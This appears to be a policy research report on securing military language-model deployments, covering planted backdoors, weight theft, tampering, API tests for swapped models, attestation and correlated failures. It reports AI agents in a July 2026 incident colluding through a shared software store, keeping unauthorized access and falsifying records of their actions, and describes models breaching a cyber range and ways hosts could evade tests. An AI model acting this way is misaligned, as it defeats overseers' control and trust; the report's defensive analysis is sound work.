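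Almost all of these experiments involve backdoors that researchers added by fine-tuning a finished model. Backdoors planted during the original training may be harder to detect. One of the few public test cases is Gaperon-8B, which *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined. The model's developers planted a harmless trigger during training, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that such backdoors may work through the same parts of the model as normal behavior. A detector that looks for unusual internal activity could then miss them.

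Finding a backdoor also doesn't remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights switch languages, using a tool that breaks activations into simpler features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the model's output. Turning off certain other features suppressed the language switching. A government that found a backdoor could try this kind of repair and test the result, but for targeting or other dangerous work it would be safer to replace the model with one from another developer.

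## Could a deployed model be stolen or replaced, and would anyone notice?

An intruder with enough access could steal or replace a deployed model under any of the four arrangements. Theft is harder to notice because the original file stays in place and keeps working. A military that holds the weights can check for a replacement in minutes by comparing its file with the approved one. An API customer can only test the model's answers. Such tests cost little to run and are good at catching a replacement of the whole model, but can easily miss a change that affects few requests. No theft or replacement of a military's language model is publicly known.

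### Why each copy is another target

Whoever steals the weights can run the model without its filters or monitoring. RAND (2024), a US research organization, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* that running a stolen frontier model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights. An adversary with a military's model could look for subjects on which the model makes mistakes and practice misleading it. If the military had fine-tuned the model on classified documents, the weights might also reveal some of the documents' contents.

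RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. One of them is finding "additional (less secure) copies". A company can protect its main copy well and still lose the model through a forgotten one. If each copy has an independent chance *p* of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one of *n* copies is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

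If *p* is 1%, for illustration, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1% with one copy, 9.6% with ten and 26% with thirty. Real copies aren't independent, since ten enclaves may run the same software and share its flaws. They also aren't equally secure, and a thief will look for the weakest.

The risk of theft probably depends more on how many organizations hold a model's weights than on how many copies exist. A hosted service runs many copies, because every group of GPUs needs the weights in memory, but one security team can look after them all. A copy at a defense contractor comes with new administrators, backups and suppliers. The developer keeps its own copies too, so delivering a model to the military adds targets without removing any. The added risk may be small if the classified site is better protected than the developer's network.

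None of this applies to an unmodified open-weight model because, as RAND points out, securing particular copies of a public model has no value. A military that runs an open-weight model has to protect only its own fine-tuned versions, its data and the integrity of the system.

### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

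| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Tracking copies of the weights across the network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, restricted interfaces to the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
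| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

A military's model is an obvious target for the attackers in the last two rows. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Classified networks already have some of what SL5 calls for, such as guards, cleared staff and isolation. But Impact Levels don't cover measures specific to models, such as restricting which software can read the weights, so they can't be converted into RAND's levels.

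Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of weights because weights are much larger than the model's answers. A server that sends ten two-kilobyte answers a second needs only 20 kilobytes per second. At that speed, copying out a model the size of Kimi K2 would take about 579 days, instead of about two hours over an unrestricted one-gigabit link. The limits would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. RAND's experts disagreed about the value of these limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

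They disagreed even more about what the top levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore based on expert judgment, and nobody has tested whether a system that meets SL4 would stop the attackers in that row. RAND also considered only theft and left protection against tampering to later work.

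### What developers and government have done since 2024

Some developers have adopted measures like the ones RAND described. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. OpenAI has moved its frontier training off the live internet. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the techniques behind a model, which can leak in a short conversation. RAND wrote that the lower levels closely match practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", but developers publish little that an outsider could use to assign them a level.

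In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the company's own AI agents kept administrator access to an internal system for at least nine days. That is a reason for doubt, because SL3 is supposed to stop a capable insider.

Government action has focused more on what models can do to other systems than on who might steal them. An executive order in June 2026 created an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" that involves the AI industry. The same week, Emil Michael said companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Michael was talking about the release of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, but a stolen copy would create the same danger even if the developer had not released the model.

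### Tampering with the system that runs the model

An intruder can change a model's answers by replacing its weights, but that means moving a very large file. Editing the standing instructions, loading a small fine-tuning add-on or redirecting some requests to another model takes far less work and leaves the approved weights untouched.

| Where the model runs | Who has access | Who watches | Who can repair it |
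|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's serving system | Engineers at the developer and its cloud partner | Their security teams; customers see only answers | The developer, for every customer at once |
| Classified cloud | Cleared staff of the cloud provider and contractors; cleared developer staff if the terms allow | The cloud provider and the government; the developer only if it runs the safety stack | The host can reload the approved version; a new model has to come from the developer |
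| Government data center | Government administrators and their contractors | The government's own security staff | The government can reload or retrain, usually without the original developer's help |

A vendor has the best chance of noticing that something is wrong with the answers, because its engineers know the model and many customers might complain. But complaints help only if the change affects many people. Even when Grok publicly praised Hitler, xAI took up to 12 hours to notice. A change that affected only one military customer's questions about one country could last much longer. A vendor is also more exposed, because its service has to accept requests from outside.

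Fewer people can get into a classified cloud, but the cloud provider's staff who monitor it may not understand the model. They look for strange logins and unexpected network traffic, and may not be able to tell whether the model's summaries have become worse. With Claude Gov, the developer had the expertise but could not see the running system. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the developer's staff could notice such changes, but more people have access.

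The security of a government data center depends on the skill of the government's staff, and even expert staff miss things. The UK's AI Security Institute spent two weeks using frontier models to search for configuration errors in a staging copy of its own research platform. It found several real problems, including a previously undiscovered error in its cloud environment that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. An attacker who could impersonate the right administrator might be able to change a model without breaking into anything else.

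AISI fixed the problems, so the exercise is also evidence that AI helps defenders. A government that runs its own models has to do this work itself for every enclave, while a vendor can do it once for all its customers.

The most useful preparation for repair is a clean copy of the whole system, called a gold image, stored where an intruder can't reach it. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes frequent comparisons between the running system and this kind of copy. Staff can use the copy to restore the approved state quickly, but they still have to find out how the intruder got in.

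### What the December 2026 cyber range result means for isolation

On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated company network for testing attackers). The range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range had stronger controls than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

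| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Without human help, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its cyber ranges before. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

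The conditions favored the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using the same models should not get these results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra starting access. A real security team might have noticed an intruder that spent 15 hours trying things. Nobody has published how often the models would succeed against a network defended by such a team.

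AISI's ranges generally begin once the attacker has access to the network, so the result also doesn't show an AI crossing an air gap. But the test does undermine the assumption that a network is safe inside because it is hard to reach from outside. An infected storage device, a corrupted software update or a bribed employee can give an attacker that first access, and RAND counts digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 methods. After that, protection depends on the internal controls, and Zero Energy's followed many of the best practices for defending a network.

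AI also makes preparation cheaper. An attacker who knows roughly what software an enclave runs can build an imitation of it and practice on that. Thirty practice runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to about $5,000. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems". RAND had assumed that mainly the most capable states have a large supply of unknown flaws, and cited such a supply to justify requiring four independent layers of security at SL4. More attackers can probably now obtain one.

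OpenAI's safeguards should keep most of those attackers from using its models this way, but open-weight models have no vendor-run safeguards. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that open-weight models trailed frontier models in its cyber tests by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that this smaller gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the frontier's more recent jumps.

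True air gaps are still a serious obstacle to an AI attacker. A hosted model can't receive prompts from a network with no outside connection, and an open-weight model needs hardware to run on. But a classified enclave with its own language model already has that hardware. An intruder with a stolen user account might use the enclave's own agent to attack the network, particularly if nothing filters the agent's requests. Limiting which tools the agent can use would reduce this danger, as would a filter that can block requests.

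Isolation can also fail by accident. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, ran hacking exercises in an environment meant to have no internet access. A configuration error let the models reach the public internet. Military networks have stricter procedures than a testing company, but the case is a reason to test isolation regularly instead of assuming it works.

### What a cryptographic hash proves

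A holder of the weights can check them with a cryptographic hash, the "fingerprint" that staff compare when they bring a model onto a classified network. SHA-256, a common type, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Changing one number in a trillion-weight model produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. A server that reads two gigabytes per second can check a model the size of Kimi K2 in a little over eight minutes.

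Matching codes show that the file on the disk is the one officials approved, but only if the approved code and the computer doing the check can both be trusted. The approved code has to come from somewhere the intruder couldn't change it, such as a signed record on another system. An intruder who controls the computer can make it display a match even when the codes differ.

A matching hash can't rule out a backdoor from training, and it applies only to the file. Someone could still load different weights into memory after the check, add a fine-tuning file, or change the instructions, filters or routing. To detect these changes, the government would have to keep approved hashes for every component and check them each time the system starts.

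A hash mismatch does not prove sabotage, because the hash also changes when a host routinely converts the weights to a lower precision. The sensible response is to test the converted file and approve it under its own hash.

### Testing a model through its API

An API customer never sees the model's weights. The customer can compare answers, but a language model generates words partly at random, so two identical copies can give different answers to the same question. Tests for a replaced model therefore compare patterns across many answers.

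Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out one of the first rigorous methods. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, several times each. A simple formula then scores how similar any two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. If the service runs the same model, its answers should resemble the trusted copy's about as much as each set resembles itself. The test statistic is

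average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

A value well above zero suggests different models. With 25 prompts, ten answers to each and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting reduced precision in the weights or a hidden watermark in the text. That figure assumes the tester can see individual tokens. Detection was weaker with plain text, which is what most services return. The test caught every replacement of the whole model, even with plain text, except between related Llama models, where it caught about three quarters in the examples that Gao and colleagues give. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time.

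Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights, and one differed about as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. Some of the differences may have come from cost-saving changes or software errors, which the test can't distinguish from an attack.

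Wu and colleagues made the test cheaper in August 2026 by asking for a single token at a time. Ventor-QTest's prompts ask a model to make a random choice among a few digits. The tester sends each of 12 prompts 50 times, counts the digits and compares the counts with the probabilities that a trusted service reports. Suppose the trusted model picks 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities *p* of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the tested service picks them with frequencies *q* of 70%, 20% and 10%. The difference is

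Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*) = 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.2 ln 0.667 + 0.1 ln 0.5 ≈ 0.085

The method corrects this number for chance and averages it over the 12 prompts. Wu and colleagues calculate that 600 calls give about a 90% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.031. They tested one DeepSeek model through seven services. DeepSeek's own service scored −0.0007, which is consistent with no difference. The six outside providers scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and the test flagged all of them. Because only one service should have passed, the experiment provides little evidence about how often the test raises false alarms.

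A flag also doesn't mean the service is worse. The lowest-scoring of the six providers had disclosed that it ran the model at 8-bit precision. On a benchmark of 89 computer tasks, DeepSeek's own service completed 53.9%, while two of the flagged providers completed more than 58%. Another completed only 37.1%, but most of its failures were timeouts, so slow servers may explain them.

Wu and colleagues added a second test to detect services that usually match the trusted model but occasionally deviate from it. The test collects 20 sequences of 500 tokens and scores every token against the trusted model. The provider with the 37.1% result had the largest deviations on this test, though it had one of the lowest scores on the first.

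| Test | Calls to the service | What else the tester needs | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 200–250 per test, with ten tests per verdict | An equal number of answers from a trusted copy | Under $1 per audit |
| *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) | 100 | 10,000 answers from a local copy | Not given |
| Wu and colleagues, single tokens | 600 | 12 calls to a trusted service | $0.0033 |
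| Wu and colleagues, long sequences | 20 | 10,000 calls to a trusted service | Not given |

All of these tests need a trusted copy of the model, and the obstacle is getting one, not money. For a closed model, the only copy may belong to the vendor under examination. A military customer could record the service's answers on the day officials approve it and compare later answers against them. This detects change, but it can't show that the service was right on the first day. A government with a static copy of the same version can use it as the reference, and several enclaves could check one another in the same way.

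Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 a year. Even when the host is honest, the same weights can give slightly different answers on different hardware or software. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by measuring the variation among a range of legitimate setups, then looking for answers too unusual to fit any of them.

Deliberate evasion is harder to detect. A host, or an intruder in the host's system, could recognize test prompts and send only those to the approved model. A prompt that asks for a random digit 50 times in a row is easy to recognize, so the rank-based test uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic. A military tester could also mix in prompts from old, declassified work. Even so, if an intruder changes the answer to one request in a thousand, a 600-call test has about a 45% chance of including at least one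 changed answer, and one odd answer wouldn't raise the average enough to notice. A change limited to one subject is as hard to find by chance as a backdoor's trigger.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware can provide evidence that answers can't. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined tests like these against hosts that lower the precision, mix in another model at random or evade benchmarks. They concluded by pointing to trusted execution environments, which are protected areas inside a processor that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Running a model in one is called confidential computing. The check works roughly as follows:

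1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for it.
2. When the server starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads. The system can include the weights and settings in this record.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number. The chip signs the number together with the hashes, so that nobody can replay an old response.
4. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the approved list. If they match, the customer sends prompts encrypted so that only the protected area can read them.

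This extends the hash check to a machine the customer can't inspect. It can also make theft harder, because the owner of the weights can encrypt them and release the key only to a server that has passed the check. A contractor's administrators could then run a model without being able to copy it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

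Attestation proves which software a machine loaded, but an intruder could still exploit a flaw in that software later. Attestation covers only the components included in the measurements, so a system that measured the weights but not the standing instructions would pass with the wrong instructions. A customer also needs to know what the hashes represent. If the developer keeps its serving software secret, the customer can confirm that the software hasn't changed but not that it does what the developer promised.

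The scheme also depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer and keeping the key secret. Someone with physical access to a server may be able to extract that key and sign false reports, so the server still needs to be guarded. On an air-gapped network, staff have to bring in the manufacturer's certificates and its lists of compromised chips by hand, and an out-of-date list could let a compromised chip pass.

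Cai and colleagues note trade-offs among security, speed and providers' willingness to adopt the technology. A mathematical proof would avoid having to trust a chip, but this method has been far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which proving a single prediction by a small image model took 41 minutes. For now, attestation is the most practical way for an API customer to get evidence about the machine itself. Only the host can turn it on, so a military that wants it would have to require it in the contract.

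## Which arrangement creates the larger single point of compromise?

A vendor-hosted service is usually the larger single point of compromise, because one break-in can reach every user. In the example below, using ten separate government sites lowers by about two thirds the risk that an attacker reaches every user, but makes it about nine times as likely that an attacker gets in somewhere. A government that keeps its only copy in one data center doesn't get this benefit. Extra sites don't protect against sabotage at the developer, because every site installs the same weights. Using models from several developers does help, but less than it would if the models failed independently, because different models often make the same mistakes.

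### A simple probability model

Suppose a compromise "reaches" a user when somebody unauthorized can alter the answers that user gets. Three probabilities describe what might happen over a year:

- *u* is the chance that someone sabotages the model at the developer, before delivery.
- *h* is the chance that someone breaks into the hosted service.
- *s* is the chance that someone breaks into any one government site that runs its own copy.

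In the model, the government has *k* sites with equal numbers of users, and a break-in at one site doesn't make a break-in at another more likely.

Hosted users all depend on the same developer and the same service, so a compromise of either one reaches everyone. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *h*)

With government-held weights, a compromise reaches everyone if someone sabotages the model at the developer or, failing that, if attackers get into all *k* sites:

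*u* + (1 − *u*)*s*ᵏ

The chance that it reaches at least some users is higher, because one bad site is enough:

1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*)ᵏ

The expected share of users affected is *u* + (1 − *u*)*s*, however many sites there are.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real military. The table uses 1% for *u*, 2% for *h* and 3% for *s*. A government site might be easier to break into than the vendor's service because it has fewer security staff, although strong isolation could make it harder.

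| Setup | Chance of reaching everyone | Chance of reaching someone | Expected share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted service | 2.98% | 2.98% | 2.98% |
| One government site | 3.97% | 3.97% | 3.97% |
| Two government sites | 1.09% | 6.9% | 3.97% |
| Ten government sites | 1.00% | 27.0% | 3.97% |

Which column matters most depends on what the attacker wants. A spy trying to steal the weights needs only one copy, so the middle column matters most, and ten sites look bad by that measure. An enemy trying to mislead a whole force on the first day of a war needs to reach everyone. For routine tampering, the expected share is probably the best guide.

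GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). With that many users, compromises would affect an average of about 51,000 people a year with the hosted service and 67,000 with government sites. But no single year would look like these averages. With the hosted service, about 97 years in 100 would pass without a compromise, and in each of the other three a compromise would affect all 1.7 million users. With ten government sites, there is about a 23% chance in a given year that attackers would get into exactly one site, affecting 170,000 users.

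### What decides the ranking

The two formulas for the chance that an attacker reaches everyone differ only in that the hosted service has *h* where the government sites have *s*ᵏ. If the same developer supplies both, the hosted service is therefore worse whenever *h* is larger than *s*ᵏ. With one site, *h* is 2% and *s*ᵏ is 3%, so the government's own data center is worse. With two sites, *s*ᵏ is only 0.09%, so the hosted service is worse. The second site provides nearly all the protection against losing everyone, while each additional site gives attackers another place to get in.

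The expected share depends on a simpler comparison between *h* and *s*. If a government guarded its sites well enough to reduce *s* to 1%, its expected share would fall to 1.99%, below the hosted service's 2.98%.

The relative benefit of separate sites depends on the developer's security. If *u* is 0.1%, the chance of losing everyone is 21 times as high with the hosted service as with ten sites (2.1% against 0.1%). If *u* is 10%, it is only 1.18 times as high (11.8% against 10%).

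The ranking can reverse if the two arrangements use different developers. A government that switched from a hosted model to an open-weight one would be worse off on this measure if the new developer's *u* were above 2.98%, even with ten perfectly guarded sites. There is no good public estimate of *u* for any developer, but American officials might well estimate a higher value for the leading Chinese open-weight models.

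### When the sites aren't really separate

The assumption that sites fail independently is the weakest part of the model. Ten enclaves may use the same operating system, the same software for running the model and the same contractor's administrators, so one flaw could expose many of them. Suppose attackers usually can't get into any site, but in one year out of thirty they find a flaw in the shared software that gives them a 90% chance of getting into each site. The average risk per site is still 3%, but the chance of reaching everyone rises from 1.00% to 2.15%, and the chance of reaching someone falls from 27% to 4.3%.

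*k* should therefore be the number of sites that fail separately, which may be much smaller than the number of networks. With Claude, an intruder who had the right access at Palantir or Amazon might have reached several classified networks, so *k* could have been close to one. Sites in a vendor-operated classified service also share a safety stack, which the developer runs wherever the model is installed. A corrupted filter could block requests at every site, or change answers if it is able to edit them, but it couldn't rewrite the weights.

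The model also treats *h* and *s* as fixed, although attackers choose their targets. A service used by the entire military is a more valuable target than any one enclave, and a foreign intelligence agency would spend more on breaking into it. But an attacker interested in one command will go after that command's site, a risk the formula misses because it assumes equal-sized enclaves. The cheap AI-run attacks in the December cyber range test could raise *s* at every site in the same month.

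These probabilities also don't measure how long a compromise lasts. One that lasts an hour counts the same as one that lasts a year, so a planner would have to combine the probabilities with the user-hours of exposure.

### Buying from several vendors

Using separate developers, unlike using separate sites, can reduce the risk from *u*. The Pentagon now says it wants several models, mainly for other reasons. In September, according to Vincent, Emil Michael said it had been a mistake for the department to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of any dispute with Anthropic. He said the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week, and asked what would have happened if the department's model had fallen behind. He also said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both.

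This is a good argument for being able to switch, but weaker evidence of how well the switch went, because Michael was describing his own project. It also has little to do with compromise, since a fast, popular model can be as easy to sabotage as any other.

Contracts with several companies don't guarantee that several models are in use. Albon reported that the Pentagon had agreements with four developers from July 2025. According to Michael, it still depended on one model, presumably on its classified networks. GenAI.mil had a single supplier until the end of August 2026. Toh and Mullins cite press reports that the military is relying more broadly on OpenAI, so one dominant supplier may be replacing another.

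The benefit also depends on how a military uses the models. Suppose it has three hosted services, each with the 2.98% risk from the table, and a compromise of one doesn't affect the others.

- If each service has a third of the users, the chance of reaching everyone falls to about 0.003%. The chance of reaching at least a third of them rises to 8.7%, and the expected share stays at 2.98%.
- If an application asks all three models and takes the majority answer, an attacker needs two of them. The chance of that is about 0.26%.
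- If an application passes each task through all three in turn, one to search, one to summarize and one to draft, a single bad model can spoil the result. The chance is 8.7% for every user.

Voting is the best of these for security, but it takes about three times as much computing power and works best for questions with short answers that software can compare. Three summaries of forty port reports will almost never match word for word, so a person or another program has to judge whether they agree.

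A shared component in front of the models can undo much of the benefit of using several vendors. GenAI.mil puts three companies' models behind one portal, and an intruder who controlled the portal might be able to alter answers from all of them. The state-owned software that Wei and Shu propose has a similar weakness. If it had a 1% chance of compromise, the chance of an intruder reaching everyone would be at least 1%, even with a hundred vendors behind it.

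Wei and Shu also suggest that allies don't need identical models, only compatible interfaces and rules for logs, limits and human approval. Sabotage of one country's model would then be less likely to affect its allies. The allies would need to protect the common interface carefully, or at least each write their own software for it.

### Do different companies' models fail independently?

Engineers dealt with this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment that the teams' programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because people interpret an ambiguous specification in similar ways.

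Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a modern version with 12 models, five programming languages and 224 problems. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If the programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, the expected overlap is

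*F*₁*F*₂ / *T*

Two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests would share 1.2 failures on average by chance. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest input a program has to accept, the figure was 72%.

Majority voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt barely affected how often programs failed together, so asking one model the same question in several ways is a poor substitute for asking a second model.

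The edge-case result is worrying for armed forces, because a crisis may produce more unusual inputs than routine work does. But many of the 12 models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were small or old, and programming contests differ greatly from intelligence analysis. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to the models on GenAI.mil.

Studies of factual questions also suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, HELM, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time by chance, but they did so 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

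These baselines probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two quite different models might choose the same one. An error in the answer key would also cause good models to be marked wrong on the same question.

Kim and colleagues' other results are harder to dismiss. On HELM, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5 points. A military that buys only the best models may therefore lose more independence between them than it gains by choosing different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. So a military with contracts at two companies might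 get almost the same model from both.

They also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants independently, 0.3% would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Commands that use different models to sort intelligence reports could similarly overlook the same important report.

Evidence is mixed on whether better models make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their experiment had failure patterns less like those of other models, and that the least correlated pair was OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The studies used different tasks and measures, so both findings could be right. There is no public evidence either way for current frontier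 models on military work.

### Choosing models for diversity

The most careful recent study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), suggests that picking the right combination of models helps a little. It tested 38 models from 20 providers and allowed for how tempting each wrong answer was, which it estimated from the other models.

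They measured how alike two models are by compressing their answers to ordinary open-ended prompts. If C(*x*) is the size of answer *x* after compression and C(*xy*) is the size of both answers compressed together, the distance is

(C(*xy*) − min{C(*x*), C(*y*)}) / max{C(*x*), C(*y*)}

Suppose two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If they compress to 150 bytes together, the distance is (150 − 100) / 120, or about 0.42. If they have nothing in common, they take 220 bytes together and the distance is 1. Tieman and Markou then subtract the part that length and choice of characters would explain, which they estimate by shuffling each answer's bytes.

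Pairs of models further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the average correlation was modest, at −0.22. When five models voted, groups chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Correct answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers predicted shared mistakes less well.

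Removing one wrong answer in ten is worthwhile, and the test needs only ordinary API access. Tieman and Markou think the effect is small partly because today's models are so similar. They suspect that developers use similar data and methods, and that some models learn from others' output. They tested only questions with fixed answers and left agents to future work.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment, in which voting among three versions of a program written by AI agents cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But the paper also argues that engineers need to remeasure independence whenever a model changes. With releases as frequent as OpenAI's, a measurement could soon be out of date. Voting also can't correct bad information that every model receives. If someone has doctored the forty port reports, three uncompromised models may all produce the same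 false summary.

None of these experiments tested sabotage. An insider at OpenAI can't change Gemini's weights, so sabotage may be more independent across developers than ordinary mistakes. The exceptions are attacks on something the developers share, such as poisoned web pages that several of them collect, or a contractor that writes training examples for more than one. As a rough illustration, if voting among three models lost as much of its benefit against sabotage as it did in Nogueira and colleagues' three-program votes, the chance of a compromise would fall from 2.98% to about 1.8%, rather than to 0.26%.

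### Identical copies of a misaligned model

A model can be misaligned even if no one sabotaged it. Every copy then has the same tendencies, so in the probability model this risk is part of *u*, and adding sites doesn't reduce it. Misaligned copies might also work together, which the formulas don't cover.

Copies can act alike without communicating, because two copies of the same weights given similar prompts compute similar probabilities for the next token. If the outbreak of a war led one copy to ignore its instructions, copies in other sealed enclaves might do the same that day. Tieman and Markou warn that a population of near-identical agents "can fail as one". Choosing tokens at random adds some variety, however, and rare misbehavior would probably be scattered. If a model misbehaved in one conversation in a thousand, 100,000 conversations a day would produce about 100 unconnected bad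 ones.

Agents may do much more when they can communicate, as OpenAI's July 2026 incident showed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but they used its internal software store as a message board. More than 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack soon joined in, although they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of bounds. Some accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

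These tests were unusual because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. An assistant that summarizes reports has less reason to look for a way around its limits. Still, the incident is strong evidence that supposedly separate copies can find each other through shared infrastructure.

A hosted service has a lot of shared infrastructure, including storage, software stores and tools. Air-gapped enclaves cut those links between sites. Copies of the model inside one enclave might still find a way to communicate with each other, but they couldn't communicate with copies in other enclaves.

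Sharing also helps defenders, because they can watch and stop every copy from one place. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company uses to halt its models. It covers every job that runs a model on OpenAI's research machines, and if the system fails, those jobs' output stops. OpenAI doesn't describe it as covering military deployments. Stopping by default is sensible for research, but in a war it would create a new single point of compromise, because an enemy who disabled the control system would also disable every model connected to it.

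With ten enclaves, ten teams would have to notice the problem and act. Each would also need its own monitoring, which is expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's expanded system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The system checks a model's reasoning and internal state and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. The computing power needed grows with use, so ten enclaves wouldn't necessarily need more processors in total than one service with the same traffic. But each enclave would need its own installation and people on call, and a small site is likely to go without them.

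OpenAI says in its technical report that its product guardrails would have detected the July attack as unsafe. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgment about a test run without them. The report also concludes that security controls have to be independent of one another. One reason is that agents learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small trials of this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. A central team that relied on such records could miss an attack on every site at once.

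A government could get some of the benefits of both approaches by keeping its enclaves separate and sending their logs to a central team over one-way links. The team could compare copies of the model and spot the same odd behavior in several places, while an intruder on its network would have no route back into the enclaves. However, the enclaves would no longer be strictly air-gapped. The central team also couldn't stop a model remotely, and would have to call each site and ask someone there to do it.
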